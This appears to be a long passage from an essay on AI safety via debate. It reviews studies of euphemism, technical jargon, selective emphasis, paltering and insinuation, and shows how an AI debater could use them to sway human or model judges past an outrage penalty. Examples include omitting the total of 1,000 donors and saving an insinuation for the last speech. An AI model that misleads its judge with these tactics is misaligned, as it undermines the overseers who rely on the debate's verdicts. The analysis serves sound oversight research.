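Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, gave 1,906 US residents short descriptions of actions, each with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. Participants judged the actions more favourably when the term was agreeable, such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture". Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, gives another pair from the study, in which Emily works at either "a meat processing plant" or "a slaughterhouse".

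In the first two of the four studies, participants also rated how true and how deceptive the statements were, and whether they were lies. In the third, they rated the people who made the statements. Participants considered both kinds of description largely truthful and judged the speakers to be more moral and trustworthy than liars.

Euphemisms are hard for AI debate to handle because it relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute. A slaughterhouse is a "meat processing plant," so an opponent can offer the judge a different name for the place but can't show that this one is false.

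In the fourth study, some participants also received a detailed account of what had happened, and the choice of term then made less difference, though it still made some. A debate ought to help, because the opponent has good reason to supply the details that a euphemism leaves out. It may help less when a debater uses a word that rules an option out. Someone who has heard that payment is "inadmissible" may see no point in hearing how many transplants it would make possible.

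Walker told Kara-Yakoubian that the events were fictional and described by an unknown speaker, so participants couldn't take the speaker's interests into account. A judge in a debate knows that both sides are trying to win, and might discount their language. *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* gives some reason to doubt that this discounting would be enough. It used six scenarios about corporate conduct, some ethical and some not. Euphemisms made the unethical practices seem more acceptable, and most of the euphemisms tested also affected whether people said they would sign a petition about the practice. They still worked on respondents who thought firms were hypocritical.

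An opponent could also translate the euphemism for the judge. Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, tested something close to this in studies of bribery and fraud with a total of 3,081 participants. Euphemistic labels made the wrongdoing seem less severe, so participants were less inclined to punish it. When the researchers restated the labels in plain terms, participants revised their judgments in the right direction but not far enough. A reply such as "my opponent means a bribe" would therefore probably undo only part of the damage.

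In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of milder wording by showing 38 people 40 very short stories, each in three versions that differed in one critical word. In one story, a doctor asks a blood donor about his HIV status and the donor decides to "conceal" it, a word the researchers say can replace a blunt one such as "lie". Participants rated each act from 0 (no violation) to 5 (severe). The average was 4.09 with the blunt words, 3.61 with the milder ones and 0.74 when nobody did anything wrong.

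The euphemisms thus lowered ratings by about half a point, and participants still thought the acts were clearly wrong. After the researchers adjusted for the critical words' length, frequency, pleasantness and emotional arousal, a gap of about 0.43 points remained. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than emotional tone, which is what an outrage classifier measures.

Some of that remainder may be a reasonable response to the facts. A donor can conceal his HIV status by saying nothing, but to lie about it he has to say something false. By the test above, "lie" adds information, and a reader told only that the donor concealed his status has grounds for a milder rating. The same could be true of other word pairs in these experiments, because few English words mean exactly the same thing. "Enhanced interrogation" is vaguer than "torture", which may be why detailed descriptions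 weakened the effect in Walker's study.

Gorodnicheva and colleagues also checked whether people who enjoy careful thinking resisted the euphemisms better. They found no sign of it, although 38 people are too few to rule it out.

### Calm words that condemn

Fewer experiments concern calm language that makes something look worse. Flusberg and colleagues describe one in which participants read about a man who returned home either "totally" or "utterly" changed. Those who read "utterly" rated him as colder and less competent. Neither word is an insult, but "utterly" tends to appear alongside negative words.

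The same is true of other ordinary words. According to *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, people rate "cause" 5.1 on average on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), where 5 is neutral. Yet the ten words that most often follow it in English include "death", "damage", "pain" and "cancer". A debater could therefore make an option look worse with words that almost nobody would mark as negative. But a slightly lower opinion of Daniel is a much milder reaction than refusing to consider an option at all.

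Walker's later work on political language is closer to the kidney debate. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), a dissertation, reports eight experiments with 4,828 participants, some of whom read descriptions of changes to US voting rules. A neutral description was "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". Liberals might call the same changes "expand voting rights", and conservatives might call them "reduce election security".

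An opponent of payment needs a term much like "reduce election security." The phrase sounds administrative and expresses no anger, but it makes the policy hard to defend. When Democrats and Republicans read their own side's descriptions, they disagreed more about the policies and gave more extreme ratings. They also considered speakers who used their side's terms more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who used neutral ones. The other side's terms made speakers seem untrustworthy and closed-minded.

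Calm condemnation may therefore work best on a judge who is already inclined to agree. A debater that can guess the judge's outlook could choose its terms to match, and Carro and colleagues found that models tend to choose which side to argue in the same way. A judge who firmly supports payment would be harder to persuade, since Flusberg and colleagues report that wording effects can weaken, disappear or even reverse when people already hold strong views.

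They also cite a meta-analysis in which appeals to anger had an inconsistent effect that depended on other factors, such as the quality of the argument. In some debates, a speaker that gives up anger may lose very little. These experiments all measured how much people approved of an act or a person, not whether they had stopped weighing an option, and someone can strongly disapprove of payment after considering it carefully.

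### Technical language in an AI debate

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested wording in debates between AI models, including technical language that might make a calm verdict sound authoritative. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side had three turns to describe the scene, argue its case and rebut the other side. Both had the same evidence and were told not to invent any.

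The researchers generated an ordinary debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They did this for both the side that was right and the side that was wrong, with two versions of each, which gave 64 manipulated debates and 4 ordinary ones. Manipulating each side in turn would let them separate the effect of presentation on the votes from the effect of the truth.

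Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit. Across all four manipulations, votes shifted 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A shift of that size would turn an even split into nearly 59% of the votes for the manipulated side. The table gives the estimate for each manipulation.

| Manipulation | What it relies on | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
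|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Early information colours what people make of later information | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | People overlook flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Technical or legalistic language sounds more credible | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Longer speeches seem better | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four estimates is statistically significant. The study's plan called for only 80 people per manipulation, too few to reliably detect an effect of this size. The results also do not show that the manipulations differ in strength. The best reading is that presentation as a whole moved the judges and jargon may have contributed.

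If jargon really did add 7.2 points in the kidney debate, a debater under an outrage penalty would benefit from using it. In the earlier example with λ = 0.2, the heated speech scored 0.06 less than the calm one. A speech with jargon would gain 0.072 and incur almost no penalty.

The experiment's design probably made the manipulations look stronger than they would be in practice. Before showing the debates to people, the researchers tested them on six language models. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The opponent also kept its original speeches, so it couldn't point out that the jargon added nothing, as it could have in a live debate.

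Without any help, 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side when asked afterwards. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who recognise a manipulation may discount it. But voting against a side may instead have made judges readier to call it biased.

Speaking order also seemed to matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story and there were only four stories, so some of this difference could come from two stories being easier than the others.

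Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their vote were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A judge deciding whether to allow payment has no such decisive evidence. Evidence can show how many transplants payment would bring, but not how to weigh them against the risk of exploitation. That judge might therefore rely more on how the speeches sound, although this experiment can't show whether that happens.

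The jargon in the detective debates was also used differently from "inadmissible" in the kidney debate. It made an accusation sound better supported, but never ruled out a suspect. The researchers told the models which manipulations to use, and did not test whether a debater would learn to use them in training.

### Moral wording and model judges

In training, the judge is often another model, because paying people to read every debate would be slow and expensive. Emotion can sway models' judgments, though the effect seems to weaken as models become more capable. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on two sets of moral judgments. Positive emotions made the models more accepting and negative ones made them less so. These shifts reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no verdicts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*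 (2026) found that even emotional material unrelated to the question could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%.

These results support penalizing outrage. If negative emotion makes a model less accepting, a debater can gain by provoking it, and a penalty would remove some of that gain. This could help considerably in AI debate, where the judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters. But a verdict can also depend on moral vocabulary that expresses little emotion.

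Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, tested this with a problem much like the one facing Tetlock's hospital director. Four models had to recommend which of two patients should get a treatment. The treatment had an 85% chance of success for patient A and either 82.5% or 78.75% for patient B, and both stood to gain about 20 years of healthy life. Each model gave its recommendation as probabilities split between the two patients, then read a sentence about their backgrounds and answered again.

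For three kinds of background, the researchers used both a neutral and a moralized sentence. The neutral one might say patient B came from a "lower-income background", where the moralized one said "disadvantaged". When the sentence was about race, the moralized wording moved all four models further toward patient B than the neutral wording did. When it was about caring for a relative or child, the wording made no notable difference. The results for income were mixed. GPT-5.2 switched its preference to the poorer patient about twice as often with the moralized wording, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities barely changed.

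Gibson and colleagues think the models took the extra sentence as a hint about what the user wanted, and that loaded words made the hint clearer. Consistent with this, three of the models usually moved less when they couldn't see their earlier answer, and so had no sign that anyone was asking them to reconsider. A debate speech is openly meant to persuade, so a judge may be less likely to mistake it for the user's wishes.

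The experiment suggests that a debater who drops moral vocabulary may lose some influence over a model judge, as a trainer would hope. But the neutral sentences in the experiment only described the patients, whereas clinical wording still gives a verdict without the moral words. A closer test would add a sentence such as "Patient A falls outside the criteria for priority", without saying whose criteria these are or why they apply.

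Other evidence suggests that models respond to moral content in an argument, although it doesn't isolate the effect of wording. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models discussed dilemmas in which someone's welfare is sacrificed for the greater good. They rated the sacrifice less acceptable when arguments focused more on harm, but the correlations were weak (−0.16 to −0.19). The correlations may also reflect the dilemmas themselves, since a more harmful act would lead to both more talk of harm and a lower rating.

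In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how easily verdicts change when the story stays the same. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is no more than expected by chance, since 4–13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again.

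The small edits did not test whether euphemisms affect models. They removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added something irrelevant, but none replaced a loaded word with a milder one. When the researchers retold the stories from a different point of view and without the forum's slang, 24.3% of the verdicts changed. These rewrites altered the voice of the whole account, so they are closer to what a debater does when it turns an angry speech into a committee report. They also changed who was speaking, which may account for much of the effect.

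The instructions mattered even more. When the researchers varied where the instructions appeared in the prompt and whether a model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. A trainer who finds that a euphemism sways a model judge should therefore repeat the test with different instructions before blaming the euphemism.

Verdicts also changed most often in cases where the models were already inconsistent, especially when nobody was clearly at fault. Value questions worth debating are likely to be similar. But the four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may change their verdicts less often.

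*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is more encouraging. It asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then made changes that should not matter morally. The number of features the models listed often changed, but their substance stayed much the same. However, a judge could recognise every relevant feature of the kidney question and still weigh those features differently because of the word "inadmissible".

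*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the term "vocabulary trap" for cases in which incidental wording changes a model's verdict or its substantive reasons. It presents the trap as a hypothesis and proposes testing it with matched paraphrases that have been independently checked for moral equivalence. A test of softening would compare "pay donors" with "honour donors' gifts", keeping the sum of money the same. A test of forbidding would compare "monstrous" with "inadmissible". In that test, the judge's reasons would matter more than its vote, because a judge can vote against payment whether or not it has considered the extra transplants.

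## Selective emphasis

A debater that avoids all loaded words, heated or clinical, can still influence the judge through its choice of facts. *Selective emphasis* means influencing a judgment by choosing which true facts to include, repeat or leave out. An opponent of paying kidney donors might accurately and plainly describe three people whose relatives forced them to sell, but never mention how many donors there were.

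### Lies, palters and frames

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the standard account of how this works. To frame something is to select parts of it and make them more salient, or noticeable, in a way that favours a particular view. *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a summary of the account, lists what a frame can do, including defining a problem, identifying its cause and passing moral judgment on whoever is responsible. The three stories make coercion the problem and payment the cause, and they leave the judge to condemn the buyers.

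Paltering is the active use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying, which is saying something false, and from lying by omission, which is staying silent while someone goes on believing something false. For example, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems. The car has broken down twice this year, but the seller replies only that it started without trouble in freezing weather last week.

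Selective emphasis is often paltering, but not always. A debater might dwell on coercion only to make it weigh more heavily than the extra transplants, without leading the judge to believe anything false. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* defines paltering as intentional, while *When intents to educate can misinform* argues that well-meaning speakers can also do it by accident. Intent hardly matters for a debater in training, because the reward depends on the judge's vote.

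Selective emphasis also differs from *equivalence framing*, in which a speaker puts the same fact in two ways. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most respondents preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the researchers described the same programmes by how many people would die, so that the first meant 400 certain deaths, most respondents preferred the second.

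In the kidney debate, "0.3% of donors sold under pressure" and "99.7% of donors sold freely" are equivalent in that a judge who hears either one can work out the other. But a judge who hears only about three coerced donors can't work out how the rest fared.

### What the speech alone can't reveal

Consider two versions of a sentence:

- "Three donors told investigators that relatives had forced them to sell."
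- "Three of the 1,000 donors told investigators that relatives had forced them to sell."

Both versions are true, relevant and flat in tone, so an outrage classifier would score them about the same. A classifier that works sentence by sentence can't score a fact that was left out. Scoring the whole speech wouldn't solve the problem, because the first version is fair if the country has had four donors and misleading if it has had 1,000, and a classifier given only the text must score it the same in both cases.

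A classifier might still flag some of these speeches for words such as "forced", but it would probably also flag a version that included the total.

Measuring selection requires a list of the facts the speaker could have used. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave twelve language models 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote a neutral summary and then another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The researchers scored selection in each summary as the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable ones, then compared the two scores.

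When given a goal, the models still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and to describe the evidence in terms that suited the goal, for example by calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900". Checking which facts a summary contains would have missed most of this.

A debater would probably leave out much more than the models in this experiment, which were summarising six facts that fitted easily into a short text and were not rewarded for changing a reader's mind. A speech that uses all three facts on its own side and none on the other would get a selection score of 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. Almost any ordinary speech for one side would get the same score, so a trainer couldn't penalise high scores without penalising advocacy.

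### Three donors out of 1,000

An invented example shows how much a missing number can matter. Suppose a country has paid 1,000 kidney donors, and investigators found that 3 of them (0.3%) had been coerced. Before the debate, the judge guesses that the risk of coercion is 2%, and is about as confident as someone who had seen 2 coerced donors among 100.

The debater describes the three cases without saying how many donors they came from, so the judge has to guess and assumes about 20. The opponent then says, "Those were the only cases among 1,000 donors." The judge updates by adding the new cases and donors to the original 2 in 100.

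| What the judge has heard | Coerced donors | All donors | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Three cases, no total | 2 + 3 | 100 + 20 | 4.2% |
| Three cases out of 1,000 | 2 + 3 | 100 + 1,000 | 0.45% |

By leaving out one number, the debater doubles the judge's estimate, even though the full record is evidence that coercion is rare and so supports the other side. One sentence from the opponent then cuts the estimate to about a ninth of the doubled figure, which is lower than the judge's starting estimate.

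The size of the effect depends on what the judge assumes about the missing total. If the judge had assumed 150 donors instead of 20, the estimate would have stayed at 2%. A sufficiently suspicious judge therefore wouldn't be misled, but people tend not to be suspicious enough. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, showed some participants the arguments for one side of a legal dispute and showed others, the "jurors", both sides. Participants then predicted how many jurors favoured the plaintiff. Those who had seen one side overestimated support for that side. They were also more confident than participants who had seen both sides, though generally less accurate.

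The example may also be too optimistic about the opponent's reply, since it assumes that the judge uses the total correctly. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which participants were told that 80 of 800 untreated patients died, compared with 5 of 100 who took a drug. The drug halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but comparing 80 deaths with 5 can make the effect look much larger. Even with both totals available, 71% of participants who were poor with numbers overestimated the benefit, as did 25% of those who were good with them. A judge who has just heard three distressing stories could similarly give too little weight to the other 997 donors.

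### Experiments on paltering

Rogers and colleagues studied paltering in negotiations, where the speaker can also gain from the listener's mistake. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, compared with 21% who said they told outright lies that often.

That survey needs more caution than the rest of the paper. Other researchers have accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, of falsifying data in different papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about where the paper's data came from, three co-authors report that Gino was involved in collecting data for this survey but not for any of the other studies. The fourth didn't know whether she was involved in collecting data for the survey or the other studies.

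In one of those other studies, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Half could tell the truth or lie, and the other half could tell the truth or palter. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of earning a dollar, paltering 60% and lying 80%. Although paltering paid less than lying, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie, at 4.05 versus 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

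Another study tested whether paltering works face to face. Eighty students each played the owner of a plot of land worth more to a commercial developer than to a residential one. The buyer, who was secretly working with the researchers, planned a commercial development. When the seller asked about the plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." The sellers learned the buyer's real plan only after they had named their lowest price.

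| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter misled sellers almost as well as the lie, even though the sellers had asked directly. Until they learned the truth, sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally.

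People who palter judge it less harshly than the people they mislead. In an online version with 98 pairs, buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated the buyers' honesty at 2.8. Everything the buyers had said was true, but the sellers had ended up believing something false. A trainer who checks a debater's speech only for false sentences is in effect using the buyers' standard of honesty.

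In these studies, paltering damaged a buyer's reputation only once the seller found out. A debater in training carries no reputation from one debate to the next, so it has little to lose unless the opponent exposes the omission before the judge votes.

Some evidence suggests that training can make models palter more. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. The models acted as shopping assistants and had product information that customers couldn't see. After training, paltering increased by 57.8%, and the estimated harm to the customer from each instance rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale.

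Unsupported claims increased almost as much, by 55.6%, so the training seems to have made the models more misleading in general rather than teaching them to prefer true statements. In a debate, an opponent could challenge an unsupported claim, which might make paltering safer, but the experiment had no opponent. Another model labelled the text, and when the researchers asked people to label the same kinds of text, those people agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance.

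### Can the opponent supply what is missing?

One could object that all advocates select their facts. A defence lawyer doesn't present the prosecution's evidence, and nobody calls that deception, because the prosecutor will present it. AI debate likewise relies on each side to supply what the other leaves out. Liu and colleagues built selection into all their detective debates by having each side open with facts chosen to favour it. On this view, the debater who describes three coerced donors has done nothing wrong, and the fault lies with the opponent who forgets to mention the other 997.

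The objection has good support. In the image experiment by Irving and colleagues, neither player could misreport a pixel, so after naming a false digit, the liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player still won most of the time. Human judges also seem to benefit from hearing an opponent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged unfamiliar questions about science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% when they heard from a single advocate. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups started at different levels.

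Economic theory helps explain when this works. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a result from Milgrom and Roberts about interested parties who can withhold information but can't fake it. The parties will reveal all the information if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. A debate between two options usually meets this condition, because a fact that hurts one side helps the other. The condition can fail when a fact favours neither side. For instance, if there were a cheap way to recruit more deceased donors, neither debater might want to mention it.

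In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough when the person deciding is unsophisticated or poorly informed. This describes the judge in AI debate, who is supposed to know less than the debaters. Competition can make up for that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as the debaters' mostly are, but only if the party that wants a fact known can present it.

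The opponent must therefore know the missing fact. Two copies of the same model usually know the same things, which is an advantage of training a model against itself. But one copy may have found a report that the other hasn't seen, or there may be no record of the total. The opponent can still say, "We haven't heard how many donors there were." This warns the judge but doesn't give the number, and the participants in Brenner's experiment didn't allow enough for arguments they hadn't seen.

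The rules must also let the opponent present the omitted evidence. Most of the successful lies in the image experiment involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To prove that a digit was not an 8, the honest player needed to show a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, which the rules didn't allow.

In a spoken debate, the opponent is more likely to run out of words. Suppose each speech is limited to 150 words, and a debater makes six claims of 25 words that each leave out one important fact. If the opponent needs 40 words to identify a claim, supply the missing fact and explain why it matters, it can correct three of the six and has 30 words left to make its own case.

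Irving and colleagues have a partial answer. In their version of debate, a debater can win by exposing one flaw in the other side's case and doesn't have to correct all six claims. They also suggest telling judges to penalize statements that the other side has shown to be misleading. Both rules would make omissions riskier. But every speech leaves something out, so the judge would still have to decide which omissions were serious, and people may disagree about that when the question is one of value.

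Even a complete correction helps only if the judge cares about the number. A judge who considers freedom from coercion sacred may find 3 cases in 1,000 no more acceptable than 3 in 20, and may be offended that the opponent brought up the total at all. In the survey by Elías and colleagues, some respondents disregarded the number of extra transplants. They might also disregard the number of coerced donors, unless it is zero.

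## Insinuation and dog whistles

The debater who described three coerced donors left out a number, and the opponent could repair most of the damage by supplying it. A debater can also leave out the accusation itself and rely on the judge to infer it. For example, "One may ask who has always taken an interest in the organs of the poor" makes no claim the opponent could disprove. "We are stewards, not owners, of our bodies" is even harder to answer because only some judges will notice a coded message in it.

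### How a judge works out an insinuation

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people convey more than they say. He used *implicature* for something a speaker conveys without saying, which the listener works out from context. On his account, listeners assume a speaker is trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. When a remark seems to fall short, they look for something else the speaker might have meant.

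Torices (2021), in *Understanding dogwhistles politics*, gives an example in which Dev asks where his slippers are and Ravi replies that the dog is having a good time in the backyard. Dev concludes that the dog has the slippers, because otherwise Ravi's reply would not answer his question.

A judge can get from the kidney sentence to an accusation in the same way:

1. The debater has said only that someone may ask a certain question. It hasn't answered the question or named anyone.
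2. Taken literally, this is irrelevant. The judge has to decide whether to pay donors, not who has shown an interest in organs in the past.
3. But the debater is arguing against payment and has few words to spare, so the remark presumably helps its case.
4. The likeliest answer to the question is organ traffickers, who buy from people too poor to refuse.
5. That answer would help the case if the supporters of payment were like the traffickers.
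6. The debater could expect the judge to make this connection and did nothing to prevent it. The judge therefore takes it to mean that supporters of payment prey on the poor.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on what the judge already believes. A judge who had never heard of organ trafficking would be puzzled. Another judge might settle on a milder reading, a plain moral argument that payment would attract traffickers unless the law kept them out.

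Grice was describing cooperative conversation, whereas debaters compete. But each debater still needs the judge to follow what it says, so the steps work as long as the judge expects speeches to be relevant. Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that someone who insinuates cooperates only up to a point, relying on the listener to find the relevant meaning and then refusing to acknowledge that meaning.

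### Cancelling and denying

A speaker can *cancel* an implicature by adding words that rule it out. Suppose the debater continues, "I don't mean the supporters of this bill, who only want to help patients." The addition is odd, but it doesn't contradict the previous sentence. It would if the debater had said outright that the supporters were predators. Grice used this as a test of whether a speaker has implied something or stated it.

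*Plausible deniability* concerns what a speaker can get away with when challenged. Torices distinguishes cancelling a suggestion from denying it by what the speaker admits. A speaker who cancels ("I can see how that sounded, and I didn't mean it") accepts that the listener had reason to hear the suggestion, while one who denies ("I suggested no such thing") attributes it to the listener's imagination.

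Cancellability is a yes-or-no test of whether the added words produce a contradiction, while deniability comes in degrees and depends on the setting. A speaker could easily deny the implication of the kidney sentence in a lecture on the history of transplants, but much less easily in a reply to one of the bill's sponsors.

Torices points out that Ravi looks unhelpful if he denies having meant that the dog has the slippers, because he has no other reason for mentioning the dog. The debater would similarly have to explain why it used 15 of its 150 words on a question it didn't want answered. It avoids having to explain if it saves the remark for the last speech of the debate, when nobody can challenge it.

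### Why denials work, and when they fail

Camp describes insinuation as communication "off record". The speaker says something harmless to convey something risky, and can fall back on the harmless meaning if anyone objects. In 1926 a Michigan newspaper reported that bandits had picked up a bank cashier in the street, asked about his children, and asked whether it would be a pity if anything happened to break up such a nice family. They made no explicit threat, but the cashier was close to hysterics.

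Camp is puzzled that such denials often work even when everyone involved knows what the speaker meant. Camp's explanation is that the listener relies on tone, setting and shared background, which are obvious to the people present but hard to prove to anyone else. The speaker can pretend the conversation had a different background, in which the same words would have been innocent.

This leaves the opponent with poor options. Replying "That's not true" would deny only that someone may ask the question. If the opponent spells out the accusation, it enters the debate, and the debater who made the remark can then say that those were the opponent's words. Ignoring the remark lets the accusation stand. Camp notes that a listener can also play dumb and respond only to the literal words, for instance by asking, "Who has, and what does that have to do with this bill?" The debater would then have to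 make the accusation openly or leave its remark looking pointless.

Camp argues that a speaker can credibly deny an insinuation only while the words have at least one other reasonable reading in that setting. If all the reasonable readings have the same objectionable consequence, the speaker is answerable for it, whatever they claim to have intended. Camp is disagreeing with the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who argues that listeners can never pin an insinuation on anyone because it depends on private intentions.

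American courts often reason this way. In one case, anti-abortion activists published the names and addresses of doctors, greying out the names of the wounded and striking through the names of the dead. They never wrote that they would hurt anyone, but the court still treated the material as a threat, partly because several abortion providers had recently been murdered. Courts are more literal about testimony. They hold that a witness who misleads with a true answer doesn't commit perjury, because a lawyer is there to press for a better one. In a debate, the opponent can also press the speaker, but only if the opponent has a turn left.

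By Camp's test, the kidney debater can deny having called the supporters predators, because it might have meant that payment would attract predators, but not having suggested that payment endangers the poor, since both readings imply this. If it had said, "The bill's sponsors must be delighted that so many poor people have two healthy kidneys," a denial would fail, because the remark has no innocent reading in a debate about payment.

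The test suits AI debate because it depends on what a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable listener to understand, so it can be applied without establishing what the debater intended or whether a language model intends anything. Someone still has to decide which readings are reasonable, and people who disagree about selling organs may disagree about that too.

### When everyone knows what the speaker meant

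A speaker can try to make a denial believable by hiding some of their intentions. Grice imagined an employee who plays bridge against the boss and wants the boss to win. When the employee gets a good hand, he fakes a smile. He wants the boss to see that the smile is deliberate and infer that the hand is good, but not to realise that he was meant to see this. If this works, the boss learns about the cards without feeling that he has been told. A debater could do much the same with an apparent slip of the tongue, such as "the traffickers, or rather the supporters".

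Other denials convince nobody, and philosophers disagree about whether these still protect the speaker. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* takes an example from Camp in which an estate agent tells a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in a "more transitional" neighbourhood. When they ask whether this is because they are Black, she denies it. The couple may find the denial absurd. But according to Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, the agent has deniability if the couple don't know that she was alluding to their race, because people shouldn't act on what they don't know.

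On this view, a speaker loses deniability once the audience knows what the speaker meant. People may still hold back because responding would do them too much harm, for example if the speaker controls a grant they need. Dinges and Zakkou call this *untouchability* and treat it as a separate phenomenon.

Berstler replies that social rules can give a speaker deniability even when everyone knows what the speaker means. MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* illustrates her view with an example in which Brad has leaked company information to a competitor. At the next meeting, Linda looks pointedly at him and says she knows that nobody there would ever dream of leaking. Everyone who knows about the leak understands her. But colleagues often tacitly agree that they may be hostile as long as they keep it out of the official conversation, so if Brad protests openly, he is the one who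 breaks the agreement.

Open secrets can also protect a speaker. In another of Berstler's examples, everyone in an office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair, but nobody admits to knowing. When Mark asks how to improve relations among the staff, a colleague mutters that the office needs fewer extracurricular activities. Mark can't object without showing that he understood the remark, which would acknowledge the affair.

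Berstler presents no data showing that these rules exist. She argues that if they do, speakers have good reason to exploit them, and that the protection they provide deserves to be called deniability. This seems plausible for offices, but the rules she describes govern what people acknowledge in public, so a judge who understands the kidney insinuation and disapproves of it can still vote against the debater. The opponent has to respond publicly, which puts it in Brad's position.

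An outrage penalty could make that position worse. Suppose the insinuation scores 0.1 for outrage and the opponent's indignant reply scores 0.7. At λ = 0.2, the debater loses 0.02 and the opponent loses 0.14 for objecting. MIT News reports that Berstler advises answering indirect speech with clever indirect speech. In a debate, this would give the judge a second insinuation to interpret.

### Overt and covert dog whistles

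An insinuation can work on anyone who shares the necessary background. *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of political dog whistle, which Saul's later work calls overt and covert. An *overt* dog whistle carries a coded message that its intended audience recognises and other people miss. A *covert* dog whistle stirs an attitude in listeners who are unaware of its influence. Speakers can use either kind intentionally or unintentionally.

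| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | George W. Bush speaks of "wonder-working power" in a 2003 address | Someone says that "wonder-working power" helped them catch a late train, and a stranger takes them for a fellow Christian |
| Covert | A campaign advert about crime shows a photograph of a Black prisoner | News programmes replay the advert in reports on negative campaigning |

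Bush's phrase comes from an evangelical hymn about the power of Christ. Evangelicals could hear that Bush was one of them, while most other people heard ordinary political uplift. Existing theories can explain such cases. Saul notes that Camp discusses a similar example, in which Bush mentioned an old ruling on slavery to opponents of abortion. Camp treats it as insinuation because the intended listeners are meant to recognise the message.

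Covert dog whistles, by contrast, work only if the listener doesn't recognise them. The advert in the table concerned Willie Horton, who raped a woman and stabbed her partner while on temporary leave from a Massachusetts prison. Supporters of George H. W. Bush used it in 1988 against Michael Dukakis, who had been governor during the prison-leave programme. The advert never mentioned race and seemed to be about crime, so it could influence the many viewers who would have rejected an openly racist message.

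In the kidney debate, "We are stewards, not owners, of our bodies" would be an overt dog whistle to religious judges. A covert one might be saying that payment would draw "mostly inner-city donors". Some American judges might then let their feelings about race affect their view of payment while believing they were thinking only about poverty.

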